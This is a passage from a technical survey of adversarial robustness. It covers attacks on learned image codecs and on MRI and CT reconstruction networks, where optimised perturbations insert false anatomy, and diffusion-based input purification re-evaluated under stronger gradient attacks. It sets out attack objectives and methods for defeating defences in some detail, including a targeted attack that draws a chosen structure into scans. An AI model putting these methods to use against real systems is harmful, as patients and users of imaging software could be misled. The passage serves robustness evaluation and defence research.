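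Kovalev and colleagues announce an analysis of how attacks affect vision models after decoding, but report no results from it. NIC-RobustBench reports results for a classifier (ResNet-50), a detector (YOLO11) and a depth-estimation model, though not for JPEG AI. The largest effect was on QRes-VAE at one of its three settings, where classification accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections, fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most other changes were small, and in 14 of the 38 codec settings the detector scored slightly better on attacked images than on clean ones.

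Bychkov and colleagues conclude that detection suffers significantly while classification and depth estimation are robust. The gap between detection and classification is less clear, since their largest drops are about equal and scores that move in both directions suggest a lot of noise. The low average drops are not very reassuring either, because the attacker in these tests tried only to distort the picture. An adaptive attacker would include the detector in the loss.

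The detector and the reviewer may get different pictures from the same JPEG AI file, because a vehicle could decode it with the simple transform and a workstation with the demanding one. Some systems may not decode the file into a picture at all. Pinheiro reports that researchers have already segmented satellite images directly from JPEG AI's latent representation.

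## Medical image reconstruction

To keep scans short, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners usually record only some of the data that would determine the image, and software has to supply the rest. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) write in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* that a full set of measurements would take several hours, while patients typically spend a few minutes in the scanner.

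Neural networks can now replace older algorithms for reconstructing medical images from scanner measurements. A small change to the measurements can make a network's image show tissue that isn't there or omit tissue that is. Researchers disagree about whether the older algorithms are any safer.

### Many images fit the same scan

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the brightness of the image varies in waves of each width and direction. Engineers call the collection of these measurements k-space. If $x$ is an image with $N$ pixels and $y$ contains the $m$ measurements, then

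$$y=Ax+e$$

The matrix $A$ takes the image's Fourier transform and keeps only the frequencies that the scanner samples, and $e$ is noise. Computed tomography (CT) follows the same equation with a different $A$, because it measures X-ray projections from various directions. Recovering $x$ from $y$ is an inverse problem.

When there are fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the data. For example, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) reconstructed knee images of 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* that such measurements generally do not determine the image, even without noise.

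A row of four pixels with brightness $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ has a Fourier transform of four numbers, one of which gives the strength of the finest possible stripes. A scanner could skip measuring that number to save time.

| Image | $a+b+c+d$ | $a-c$ | $b-d$ | Skipped: $a-b+c-d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped: 7, 3, 7, 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The scanner returns the same three numbers for both images. The difference between the images, (2, −2, 2, −2), is in the kernel of $A$, the set of image changes that don't affect the measurements. Whether the reconstruction has stripes therefore depends entirely on the method's prior, its assumption about which images are likely.

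Total variation (TV) minimisation, a common classical method, picks the image that fits the measurements with the least change between neighbouring pixels. Here it would choose the flat image. A neural network learns its prior from earlier scans. Suppose nine out of ten earlier patients with these measurements had flat tissue and one had stripes. A network trained by regression, to output the single image with the smallest average squared error, would return the average (5.2, 4.8, 5.2, 4.8), which matches none of the patients. A generative model that samples from the distribution would return the flat image nine times out of ten and the striped one otherwise.

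A reconstruction method may wrongly add structures to a patient's image or remove them, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. According to *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a 2025 review, the risk of hallucinations rises as the scanner takes fewer samples.

### Accuracy against stability

Structures that the scanner can barely detect cause a different problem. Suppose the stripes come with a slight overall brightening, so the striped image is 7.02, 3.02, 7.02, 3.02. The first measurement is then 20.08 instead of 20, and the other two are still zero. A network that reconstructs both images correctly has to draw full stripes when the first measurement rises by 0.08. Its output changes by an L2 distance of 4, which is 50 times the change in the measurement.

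An attacker who adds 0.08 to the measurement of flat tissue therefore puts stripes into the reconstruction. A network that gave little weight to differences this small would resist the attack, but it would also miss the stripes in every patient who had them. The ill-conditioning here comes from the measurement, whereas in the autoencoders above it comes from the network's layers.

Gottschling and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict mathematically. According to Buğday and colleagues' summary of their results, better performance can raise the probability of hallucinations, both in neural networks and in many other reconstruction methods. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) similarly says that deep learning seems unable to compute high-accuracy solutions stably, even for linear problems. But it also argues that when the noise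 is large to begin with, networks can be very robust relative to that noise.

### Three stability tests

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) began the debate with *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, in which they ran three tests on networks for MRI and CT.

The test for tiny perturbations looks for a small change $r$ to the image that greatly changes the reconstruction. In the version published as a preprint, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), the attacker solves

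$$\max_r\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\right\|_2^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

by gradient ascent, where $f$ is the network and $\lambda$ penalises large changes. A variant measures the distance from the true image instead of the original reconstruction. For the test on small details, the researchers added card symbols and letters to an image and checked whether they were still visible after reconstruction. They also changed the number of samples, because more data ought to give a better picture.

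All six networks are regression networks, since they learned from examples to produce one image per scan. DAGAN comes closest to a generative model because its training includes a GAN-style discriminator. A dash in the table means the main article gives no result.

| Network | Scan | Data sampled | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI | 60% | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
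| Deep MRI | Heart MRI | 33% | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI | 15% | Substantial artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI | 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | CT | 50 lines | Moderately unstable | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT | 50 lines | – | All lost | Much worse image |

Antun and colleagues note that Ell 50's failure on details may not be surprising, because its training images contained only ellipses. Deep MRI's results are more worrying because, although it preserved symbols absent from its training images, an invisible perturbation produced artefacts that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. A larger perturbation may be less dangerous, because it distorted the image so badly that a doctor would have rejected it.

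As a check, they ran a classical method based on compressed sensing, which looks for the simplest image consistent with the data. In the Deep MRI and MRI-VN experiments, the perturbations had no visible effect on the images this method reconstructed. They concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods.

### Attacking the classical method as well

However, the researchers had optimised these perturbations against the networks. The classical method therefore faced only a transfer attack, the easier kind of test to pass. Genzel and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each method instead:

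$$\max_{\|e\|_2\le\eta}\ \left\|\text{Rec}(Ax+e)-x\right\|_2$$

where $\text{Rec}$ is either a network or TV minimisation. TV minimisation is itself an iterative procedure, so they computed its gradient by working backwards through the iterations. To make this feasible they used fewer iterations than usual, which could have weakened the attack on TV. But that would only make TV look more robust, so it does not weaken their argument that networks do at least as well.

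They tested more than 25 regression networks. Some clean up a rough first reconstruction, and others alternate between a neural network and a step that moves the image closer to the measurements. In every scenario, they found networks at least as robust to worst-case perturbations as total variation (TV) minimization, and the networks handled medium and high levels of random noise better than TV did.

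On knee scans from fastMRI, a public MRI dataset, total variation (TV) minimization blurred fine details until the image resembled an oil painting. The networks' images stayed sharp, and the centre of the knee, the region of most medical interest, was largely unaffected. Large perturbations produced small vessel-like structures in the surrounding fat. On simulated images made of ellipses, strong attacks produced false ellipses. These also appeared when Genzel and colleagues reconstructed the same perturbed measurements with TV, so they argue that the attack had added real ellipse features to the data and that the network was right to reconstruct them. Perturbations made for TV did not affect the networks.

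They blame some of the earlier instabilities on training without noise. In one test on handwritten digits, a network trained on noiseless data failed abruptly when the perturbation's norm reached about 15% of the measurements' norm. The same network trained with added random noise did not. Noiseless training probably does not explain everything Antun and colleagues found, because AUTOMAP's training data contained noise.

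The scanner's sampling pattern also affects robustness. Reconstructions from both total variation (TV) and a neural network were more fragile when k-space was sampled along parallel lines than along lines through its centre, even though the parallel lines covered more of the data (23% versus 17%).

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared trained networks, untrained networks and classical sparsity-based methods on adversarial perturbations, unfamiliar data and the recovery of small features. They found that the best deep learning methods gave better images "without compromising robustness". *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, describes their finding that one of the classical methods was sensitive to small perturbations too.

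These replies weaken the claim that instability is peculiar to deep learning, but they do not show that the networks are safe. Two reconstructions with the same L2 error can carry different risks, because a doctor can see that a blurred total-variation image is poor, while a sharp image with a false vessel looks trustworthy. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that their error measure is insensitive to several kinds of visual distortion, and that even the winning networks in a fastMRI competition missed some tiny, rare signs of disease.

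The provable robustness of total variation (TV) minimization is compatible with the successful attacks on it, although Buğday and colleagues see a contradiction. The guarantee limits the error to a constant times the size of the perturbation, provided that the true image has few changes in brightness. Attacks can therefore cause some error without violating the guarantee, and a real knee image satisfies the condition only approximately.

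Software that analyses a reconstructed image can be fooled even when the reconstruction is good. Genzel and colleagues fed the output of several reconstruction methods, including total variation (TV) minimization, into a digit classifier and attacked each method and the classifier together. Every combination failed at some perturbation size, while the digit in the reconstruction was still recognisable.

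### Diffusion models

Genzel and colleagues did not test generative models, but expected them to be similarly robust. In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) tested a diffusion model, which is generative in the strict sense. It learns from complete scans what brain images look like, without needing pairs of incomplete and complete data. To reconstruct a scan, it starts from pure noise and repeats the following steps.

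1. Compute the frequencies of the current noisy image.
2. Replace those that the scanner sampled with the measured values, with noise added to match the current step.
3. Remove a little noise with the diffusion model.
4. Correct the result with one more evaluation of the model.

With 1,000 noise levels, this takes 2,000 evaluations per image. The measurements determine the sampled frequencies, and the diffusion model fills in the rest.

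Han and colleagues used data from a study of Alzheimer's disease, training on 13,651 scans from 1,970 people and testing on 108 scans from other participants. They ran PGD on two regression networks, i-RIM and ResUnet++, and gave the perturbed measurements to the diffusion model rather than attacking it directly. They limited the perturbation to $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\|y\|_2$, so at a strength of $\epsilon=0.01$ its norm was at most 1% of the measurements' norm.

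At that strength, perturbations made on ResUnet++ distorted the grey matter in the diffusion model's reconstruction. The damage looked like brain tissue, so a clinician could miss it. Stronger perturbations produced a grainy pattern that looked like ordinary noise. Han and colleagues consider this pattern harder to notice than the artefacts of the regression networks.

This shows that an attacker does not need the diffusion model's weights, but the paper does not measure how often such an attack succeeds. It plots falling image similarity for all three models and shows example images, but does not count how many scans acquired false structures. It also does not report the effect of random noise of the same magnitude, so transfer may not explain all of the measured drop in similarity. A direct attack on the diffusion model could be stronger. Han and colleagues suggest that TV might be more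 robust to these perturbations, but did not test this.

### Drawing a white line into a scan

The attacks so far were untargeted. In February 2026, Buğday and colleagues described an attack that inserts a chosen structure. They took the network's normal reconstruction $F(y)$, drew a short white line in its centre to get a target image $x_t$, and made a mask $M$ that is 1 on the line and 0 elsewhere. The attacker then minimises

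$$\frac{\|M\odot(F(y+\delta)-x_t)\|_2^2}{\|M\|_1}+\frac{\|(1-M)\odot(F(y+\delta)-F(y))\|_2^2}{\|1-M\|_1}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small if the line appears, and the second is small if the rest of the image stays the same. The attacker can use any shape that software can draw, and does not need the true image.

The attacks targeted two pretrained networks, UNet and E2E-VarNet, on fastMRI scans of knees and brains. The paper calls both networks generative, but they are regression networks that return one image for each scan. Each attack ran for 150 steps with an L-infinity budget of 0.000001. Because the raw measurements are also tiny, the change was about 1% to 2% of the signal, roughly as large as in the diffusion experiment.

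The table compares images before and after the attack. The "input" is the image that a plain inverse Fourier transform produces without a network. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. It rounded to 1.00 for all the inputs.

| Network | Scans | Input PSNR | Reconstruction PSNR | Reconstruction SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Knee, one coil | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.95 |
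| UNet | Knee, several coils | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.82 |
| UNet | Brain, several coils | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | Knee, several coils | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet | Brain, several coils | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.98 |

The networks clearly enlarged the perturbation. But these figures measure how much the whole image changed, not whether the white line appeared, and the paper gives no success rate for the line. A short line should barely affect the SSIM of a brain scan, so a fall to 0.68 means the damage spread far beyond the line. In the examples, the attack changed the shape of the knee joint and added folds to the brain. Buğday and colleagues marked these structures themselves and report no assessment by radiologists. They also judged the brain distortions less severe than those in the knee, although UNet's scores are worse for brains.

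They treat a final loss of around $10^{-8}$ or less as evidence of success, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. With this budget, an input PSNR of 55.6 dB implies that the brightest pixels have values of at most about 0.001. An error of a tenth of that in every pixel of the line would still give a loss of $10^{-8}$.

The researchers also tried to detect the attack by reconstructing each scan with TV and comparing the result with the network's image. If TV does not hallucinate, the two should differ more after an attack. The difference scores for attacked and unattacked scans overlapped almost completely, even though the attack was not designed to evade this check. TV and network reconstructions differ in many harmless ways on every scan, so a score averaged over the whole image can hide a single false structure.

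### Attackers, noise and patient movement

An attacker would have to change the raw measurements between the scanner's receiver and the reconstruction software. Someone with that access could probably replace the finished image instead, which would be simpler. Genzel and colleagues write that medical imaging typically has no adversary, but that it is reassuring to know the limits of what could go wrong. Antun and colleagues write that faulty equipment, noise and slight movements of the patient could cause harmful perturbations.

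If no perturbation up to a certain size can cause serious damage, then noise of that size can't either, though the converse doesn't hold. Establishing this requires a proven bound, because a failed attack doesn't show that no damaging perturbation exists.

A successful attack does not show that random noise would cause the same damage. If the damage depends on how far a perturbation goes in one particular direction, noise may do much less, because it spreads over all directions. With 17,178 measurements, it typically goes only about 1/131 as far in that direction as an attack of the same length. In the fastMRI experiments by Genzel and colleagues, random noise of the same size as the large adversarial perturbations did not impair the networks. Buğday and colleagues tested only optimised perturbations, yet they conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone.

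Antun and colleagues have a better argument that harmful perturbations have a probability above zero. They added random noise, with a quarter of the perturbation's norm, to one of their attacks on Deep MRI, and the artefact remained. They infer this nonzero probability because the attack does not depend on one exact perturbation. The probability could still be far too small to matter. They say it may be difficult to estimate, because real disturbances combine random noise with effects such as movement, which do not spread evenly over all directions.

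Patient movement also changes the measurements by more than the perturbation budgets in these experiments. If a patient shifts by one pixel halfway through a scan, each later measurement of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels in the direction of the shift changes by 31% of its magnitude. Tests with 1% perturbations provide little evidence about errors caused by movement, so engineers need to test for those separately.

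A change in scanner settings can also degrade a reconstruction, without any attacker. In *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification*, Alkhouri, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained MoDL, a regression network, on scans with a quarter of the full data and then tested it on scans with half. Despite the extra data, the PSNR fell from about 33 dB to 21 dB or less, which was worse than the roughly 25 dB that remained after their adversarial attack.

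### Consistency checks and cleaning

A possible safeguard is to compute the measurements the reconstructed image would have produced and compare them with the recorded ones. This data-consistency check catches structures that contradict the measurements. It can't catch a structure in the kernel, which leaves the measurements unchanged, so the flat and striped images in the four-pixel example both pass. The check also fails if the attacker has changed the measurements. With a measured sum of 20.08, for example, the false striped image matches exactly and the true flat image doesn't.

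Genzel and colleagues found that reconstruction networks were often more accurate and more robust when they included a step that enforces consistency with the measurements. But the diffusion model that Han and colleagues tested enforces this consistency at every step and still produced false tissue. Han and colleagues suspect that the perturbed measurements misdirect the denoising process.

Alkhouri and colleagues used a diffusion model to clean the scan before MoDL reconstructs it. They formed a rough image from the measurements, added noise, removed it with the diffusion model, and passed the result to a version of MoDL that they had fine-tuned on cleaned images. They compared this method with randomised smoothing, which averages the outputs for several noisy copies of the input, and with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. The table gives PSNR on 64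 knee images.

| Method | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| MoDL alone | 32.74 dB | 24.78 dB |
| With randomised smoothing | 32.62 dB | 26.40 dB |
| With adversarial training | 32.22 dB | 30.40 dB |
| With diffusion cleaning | 33.55 dB | 33.25 dB |

The attack lowers the quality of the cleaned version by only 0.3 dB. The cleaning also worked well on brain scans, although the diffusion model was trained only on knee scans. However, the paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.004 in one place and 0.002 in another, so it is unclear how strong the attack in the table was.

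In an adaptive test, the attack optimised the perturbation through both the diffusion model and MoDL. The PSNR was only slightly lower than when the attack targeted MoDL alone. This is encouraging, but the attack ran for only 30 iterations, which is few for a diffusion model with so many random steps.

It is also unclear how the cleaning works. It can't simply delete the perturbation, because the procedure moves the image back towards the perturbed measurements after each denoising step. Part of the benefit comes from the fine-tuning, without which the result was only slightly better than adversarial training. The rest may come from more plausible values for the frequencies that the scanner skipped.

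Adding more noise hides the perturbation better, but it also hides more of the anatomy, which the diffusion model then has to regenerate. A tenfold increase in the noise's standard deviation reduces the KL divergence between the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image about a hundredfold. Alkhouri and colleagues got the best images with 150 of the 500 available noise steps. They chose that number by comparing clean scans with attacked ones, so a hospital using the same method would need examples of the perturbations it expects.

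## Generative models used to clean inputs before classification

Most research on purification is about protecting image classifiers, though Alkhouri and colleagues cleaned MRI data before a network reconstructed it. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged, so engineers can add it to a system already in use. They also don't need to know which attack to expect.

The argument for purification has three premises:

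1. Adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of ordinary images.
2. A generative model trained on ordinary images can move them back into it.
3. The image that comes out still belongs to its true class.

If all three conditions hold, the classifier receives an ordinary image of the right class and should label it about as well as any other. Early tests seemed to confirm this. Later tests with stronger attacks found much lower robust accuracy (the percentage of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly).

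### PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and DiffPure

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, built their defence on PixelCNN, a model that goes through an image one value at a time and predicts each value from the ones before it. Multiplying these predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image close to the input:

$$\max_{x^*}\ p(x^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

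Finding the most probable image within a set limit of the input would take too much computation, so PixelDefend makes a single pass and replaces each pixel value with the most probable one within that limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 16 brightness steps, so a value of 100 could become anything from 84 to 116. The defender has to guess a limit larger than the biggest change the attacker can make to a pixel value. If the limit is much too large, every image turns into the same highly probable image.

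*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) defends a classifier using a GAN's generator $G$, which turns a short random code $z$ into an image.

1. Choose a random code.
2. Take 200 gradient steps that reduce $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the generated image and the input.
3. Repeat from nine other random codes and keep the best result.
4. Give the classifier the generated image instead of the input.

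The classifier then receives only images that the generator can produce. Kos and colleagues' reconstruction feedback loop used a similar idea, with a VAE in place of the GAN.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the attacked image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Nie and colleagues used 100 of the usual 1,000 noise steps for their main CIFAR-10 test and 150 for ImageNet, a large set of photographs.

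### Are adversarial examples improbable?

Song and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel value. PixelCNN assigned the altered images systematically lower likelihoods than clean images, although it had been trained without the attacks or the classifier.

But low likelihood does not reliably predict whether the classifier will mislabel an image. Random noise of the same size also made the images improbable, yet the classifier labelled 87% of them correctly, compared with 92% without noise. Two attacks that search for especially small changes, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, lowered the likelihood less but cut accuracy to 6% and 0%.

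None of these attacks was designed to keep the likelihood high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner searched the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce and found some that closely resembled a given digit but that the classifier mislabelled. Even perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it.

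Attackers can also use diffusion models to create adversarial images, as in the AdvDiff attack. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 21.56% under AdvDiff. This figure isn't comparable with results for a budget of 8 steps, because AdvDiff doesn't keep its images within a fixed distance of an original. But it suggests that the first premise describes common attacks better than it describes adversarial examples in general.

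### How much noise to add

The other two premises are in tension because a model that reproduces its input faithfully keeps the true class but may also keep the perturbation. Nie and colleagues used NVAE, the deep VAE from the GRILL experiments, to clean photographs of faces before a classifier checked them for eyeglasses. The classifier was right on 99.4% of unattacked images and 0% of attacked ones.

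DiffPure adds noise to hide the perturbation, but the noise also hides real content, as in Alkhouri and colleagues' MRI scans. The table below shows a calculation for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, using the noise schedule from the first section. The attacker changes every value by 8 brightness steps. The image also contains a real 4 by 4 pixel object that is 20 steps brighter than its background. "Strength" is the L2 length of a change divided by the standard deviation of the noise in the same direction.

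| Noise steps | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Noise relative to the image, in brightness steps | Strength of the perturbation | Strength of the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 14 | 32 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 43 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 157 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

At 100 steps, the noise in each value is five times as large as the perturbation. But the attacker has coordinated the perturbation across 3,072 values, and together they still stand out from the noise by 10 standard deviations. At 300 steps, an ideal observer who knew exactly what object to look for, and where, would judge correctly whether it was there only 67% of the time. An observer who knew the perturbation equally well would still detect it correctly 92% of the time.

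In this example, noise erases the small object before it erases the perturbation. DiffPure can therefore work only if the diffusion model has learned from its training images to restore such objects but not the perturbation. Choosing the right amount of noise can't guarantee this.

Nie and colleagues prove two results about the noise. The first is that adding more noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, as measured by the KL divergence, but it does not establish how close they are at the chosen step. The second is an upper limit on the distance between the cleaned image and the original, which rises with the amount of noise. For CIFAR-10 and 100 steps, this limit still allows a typical change of more than 60 brightness levels per value, enough to replace most of what the image shows.

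When a diffusion model was used to clean the inputs, raising the noise from 75 to 100 steps lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% against an attack that approximates the gradient. With still more noise, robust accuracy fell again because the images lost too much content. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes how some later methods preserve content by steering the reverse process towards the input, but that input also contains the perturbation.

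### The early defences under stronger attacks

Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend and the classifier together by computing gradients through the whole cleaning pass. The attempt took about 10 hours for 100 images, but the gradients vanished and the resulting images were identical to the originals. The researchers took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find.

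Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and reduced its accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Song and colleagues had reported 69% to 70% accuracy when they combined PixelDefend with a simple form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend did not improve the robustness of a classifier that had already had strong adversarial training.

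Defense-GAN held up better, partly because its projection is imperfect. An attack built from images that the generator can produce would completely defeat a perfect projection, which would return those images unchanged. Defense-GAN's search does not always do so, which disrupts the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used a second attack, which reduced accuracy on MNIST digits to 55%.

The original Defense-GAN results gave reason to doubt the white-box evaluation. One classifier protected by Defense-GAN scored 91% to 93% against a one-step black-box attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but 98.8% against the white-box version with the same budget. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse is probably using bad gradients. Samangouei and colleagues also found that white-box accuracy was higher with 200 search steps than with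 25, and concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust. But a longer search also makes the gradient harder to compute, which would produce the same result.

### Gradients through a long random process

DiffPure is harder to test than either of these because it runs a long computation and draws fresh random numbers at almost every step. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

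The gradient passes back through every denoising step. If each of 100 steps shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.003% of it remains, and if each step enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. GRILL addressed the same problem in autoencoders, where the gradient passes through many different layers rather than repeatedly through one network.

To compute the gradient exactly, a program also has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) puts the memory needed at up to 25 GB for only five denoising steps on a 256 by 256 pixel image. Testers have used several ways around this:

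- They can ignore the cleaning step when computing the gradient, as in the crudest form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a second equation backwards to recover the gradient with little memory. It is exact in theory but sensitive to numerical error.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary gradient computation fits into memory.
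- Checkpointing stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others. It gives the exact gradient but takes longer.

Randomness causes a different error, which Expectation over Transformation reduces by averaging over many draws of the noise. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\right]$$

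PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so averaging several draws makes each step much more useful. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel value is 1 and single draws have a standard deviation of 5. One draw has the right sign 58% of the time, and the average of 20 draws has it 81% of the time.

A tester should also score the finished examples with new random draws, since an attack can overfit to the random numbers it was optimised on. The resulting success rate is an average over draws, and it may understate the risk if the attacker can try more than once. If each submission of an image has a 20% chance of fooling the system, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

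### Diffusion purification re-measured

Nie and colleagues avoided many of the mistakes in earlier tests. They optimised the attack through the entire defence and averaged over 20 noise draws, after checking that more draws would not help. Black-box attacks were less effective than white-box ones, as expected. They showed, on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, that the adjoint method's error shrinks as the steps get smaller. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

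In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked DiffPure with PGD instead of AutoAttack, also averaging over noise draws, and computed gradients with a surrogate process instead of the adjoint method. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%. Either change alone left accuracy higher, at 74.38% for PGD with adjoint gradients and 63.60% for AutoAttack with surrogate gradients.

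They also tested three other purifiers. ADP and GDMP use diffusion or closely related models, while DISCO predicts clean pixels from their surroundings. For all three, the first accuracy in the table was measured with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the kind of test the purifiers' developers had relied on.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Claimed or weaker test | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
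| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, 0.005 after normalisation (re-test only) | 92–99% | 55% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.8% |
| ADP | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 78.6% | 79.5% |

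The two Defense-GAN figures are not for the same perturbation budget, because the original test used a Carlini–Wagner attack with no fixed limit. DISCO's drop to 0% casts doubt on its good results in NIC-RobustBench, where it was one of the two strongest defences for image codecs.

DiffPure's L2 result held up. An L2 budget of 0.5 is much smaller than an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on images of this size. DiffPure therefore seems to resist perturbations that are small overall, but the larger ones that the L-infinity budget allows often defeat it.

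Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients, computed through the complete defence if memory permits and through a surrogate otherwise. Their results for SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, show that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. With adjoint gradients, SODEF seemed to raise the accuracy of an already robust classifier from 53.7% to 57.8%. With full gradients, accuracy was 49.3%, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

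A surrogate gives only an approximate gradient, but *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by checkpointing and got nearly the same accuracy for DiffPure, 45.83%. It also tested a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising, which scored 41.21%. In a similar comparison by Nie and colleagues, a sampler with fresh noise had scored 70.64% and one without it 39.86%. The advantage of randomness shrank from 31 percentage points to 5 under the better attack. The two comparisons also differ in other settings, but most of the original advantage probably arose because the earlier test handled random gradients poorly.

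### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have confirmed that the choice of gradient matters. In a study mainly of codecs as a defence, Räber and colleagues also attacked a diffusion purifier. One attack failed to produce useful gradients and left accuracy at 69% with a budget of 8/255. When they computed the gradient through the whole defence, accuracy averaged 28.1% between the 50th and 100th iterations. This attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes DiffPure's original 70.64% as an overestimate.

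*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* reports robust accuracies of 81.2% and 83.5% for two versions of its method. In the same comparison, DiffPure scores up to 81.6%, almost exactly what Nie and colleagues measured with approximate gradients. The attack used in this comparison was therefore probably too weak to show whether the new method is more robust than DiffPure.

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) and *NADD* (2026) also propose purifiers, and both test them with PGD and averaged gradients, as Lee and Kim advise. This makes their evaluations more credible, but both measure robust accuracy on only 512 images. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so a small lead over another purifier may be due to chance. *Divide and Conquer* also runs only 20 attack iterations on ImageNet, compared with 200 for PGD on CIFAR-10.

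*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much the number of attack iterations can matter. It tests purifiers that clean images of web pages before an AI agent uses them, with exact gradients through every denoising step. On 20 shopping pages, continuing the attack to 180 iterations and adding another 100 from a new start lowered the accuracy of one purifier by 15 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.5 to 30) and that of another by only 2.5 points. Averaging over eight noise draws per iteration instead of two made almost no further difference.

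The second purifier's small loss is some of the better recent evidence for diffusion purification. But the same study also raised the perturbation limit to 128/255, which lets an attacker turn any page uniform grey, and the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. With only 10 pages, it is hard to tell whether the agent could guess some answers without usable input or the attack failed to find perturbations that would have worked.

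These attacks all run for fewer than the several thousand iterations that Athalye and colleagues argue a test should allow, since making each attack take longer does not make a defence more robust. The re-measured accuracies are therefore upper bounds, and further work may lower them.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main alternative to cleaning inputs, and it does not slow image classification. The comparisons below use the best models of the same architecture, adversarially trained without extra data, that Nie and colleagues listed in 2022.

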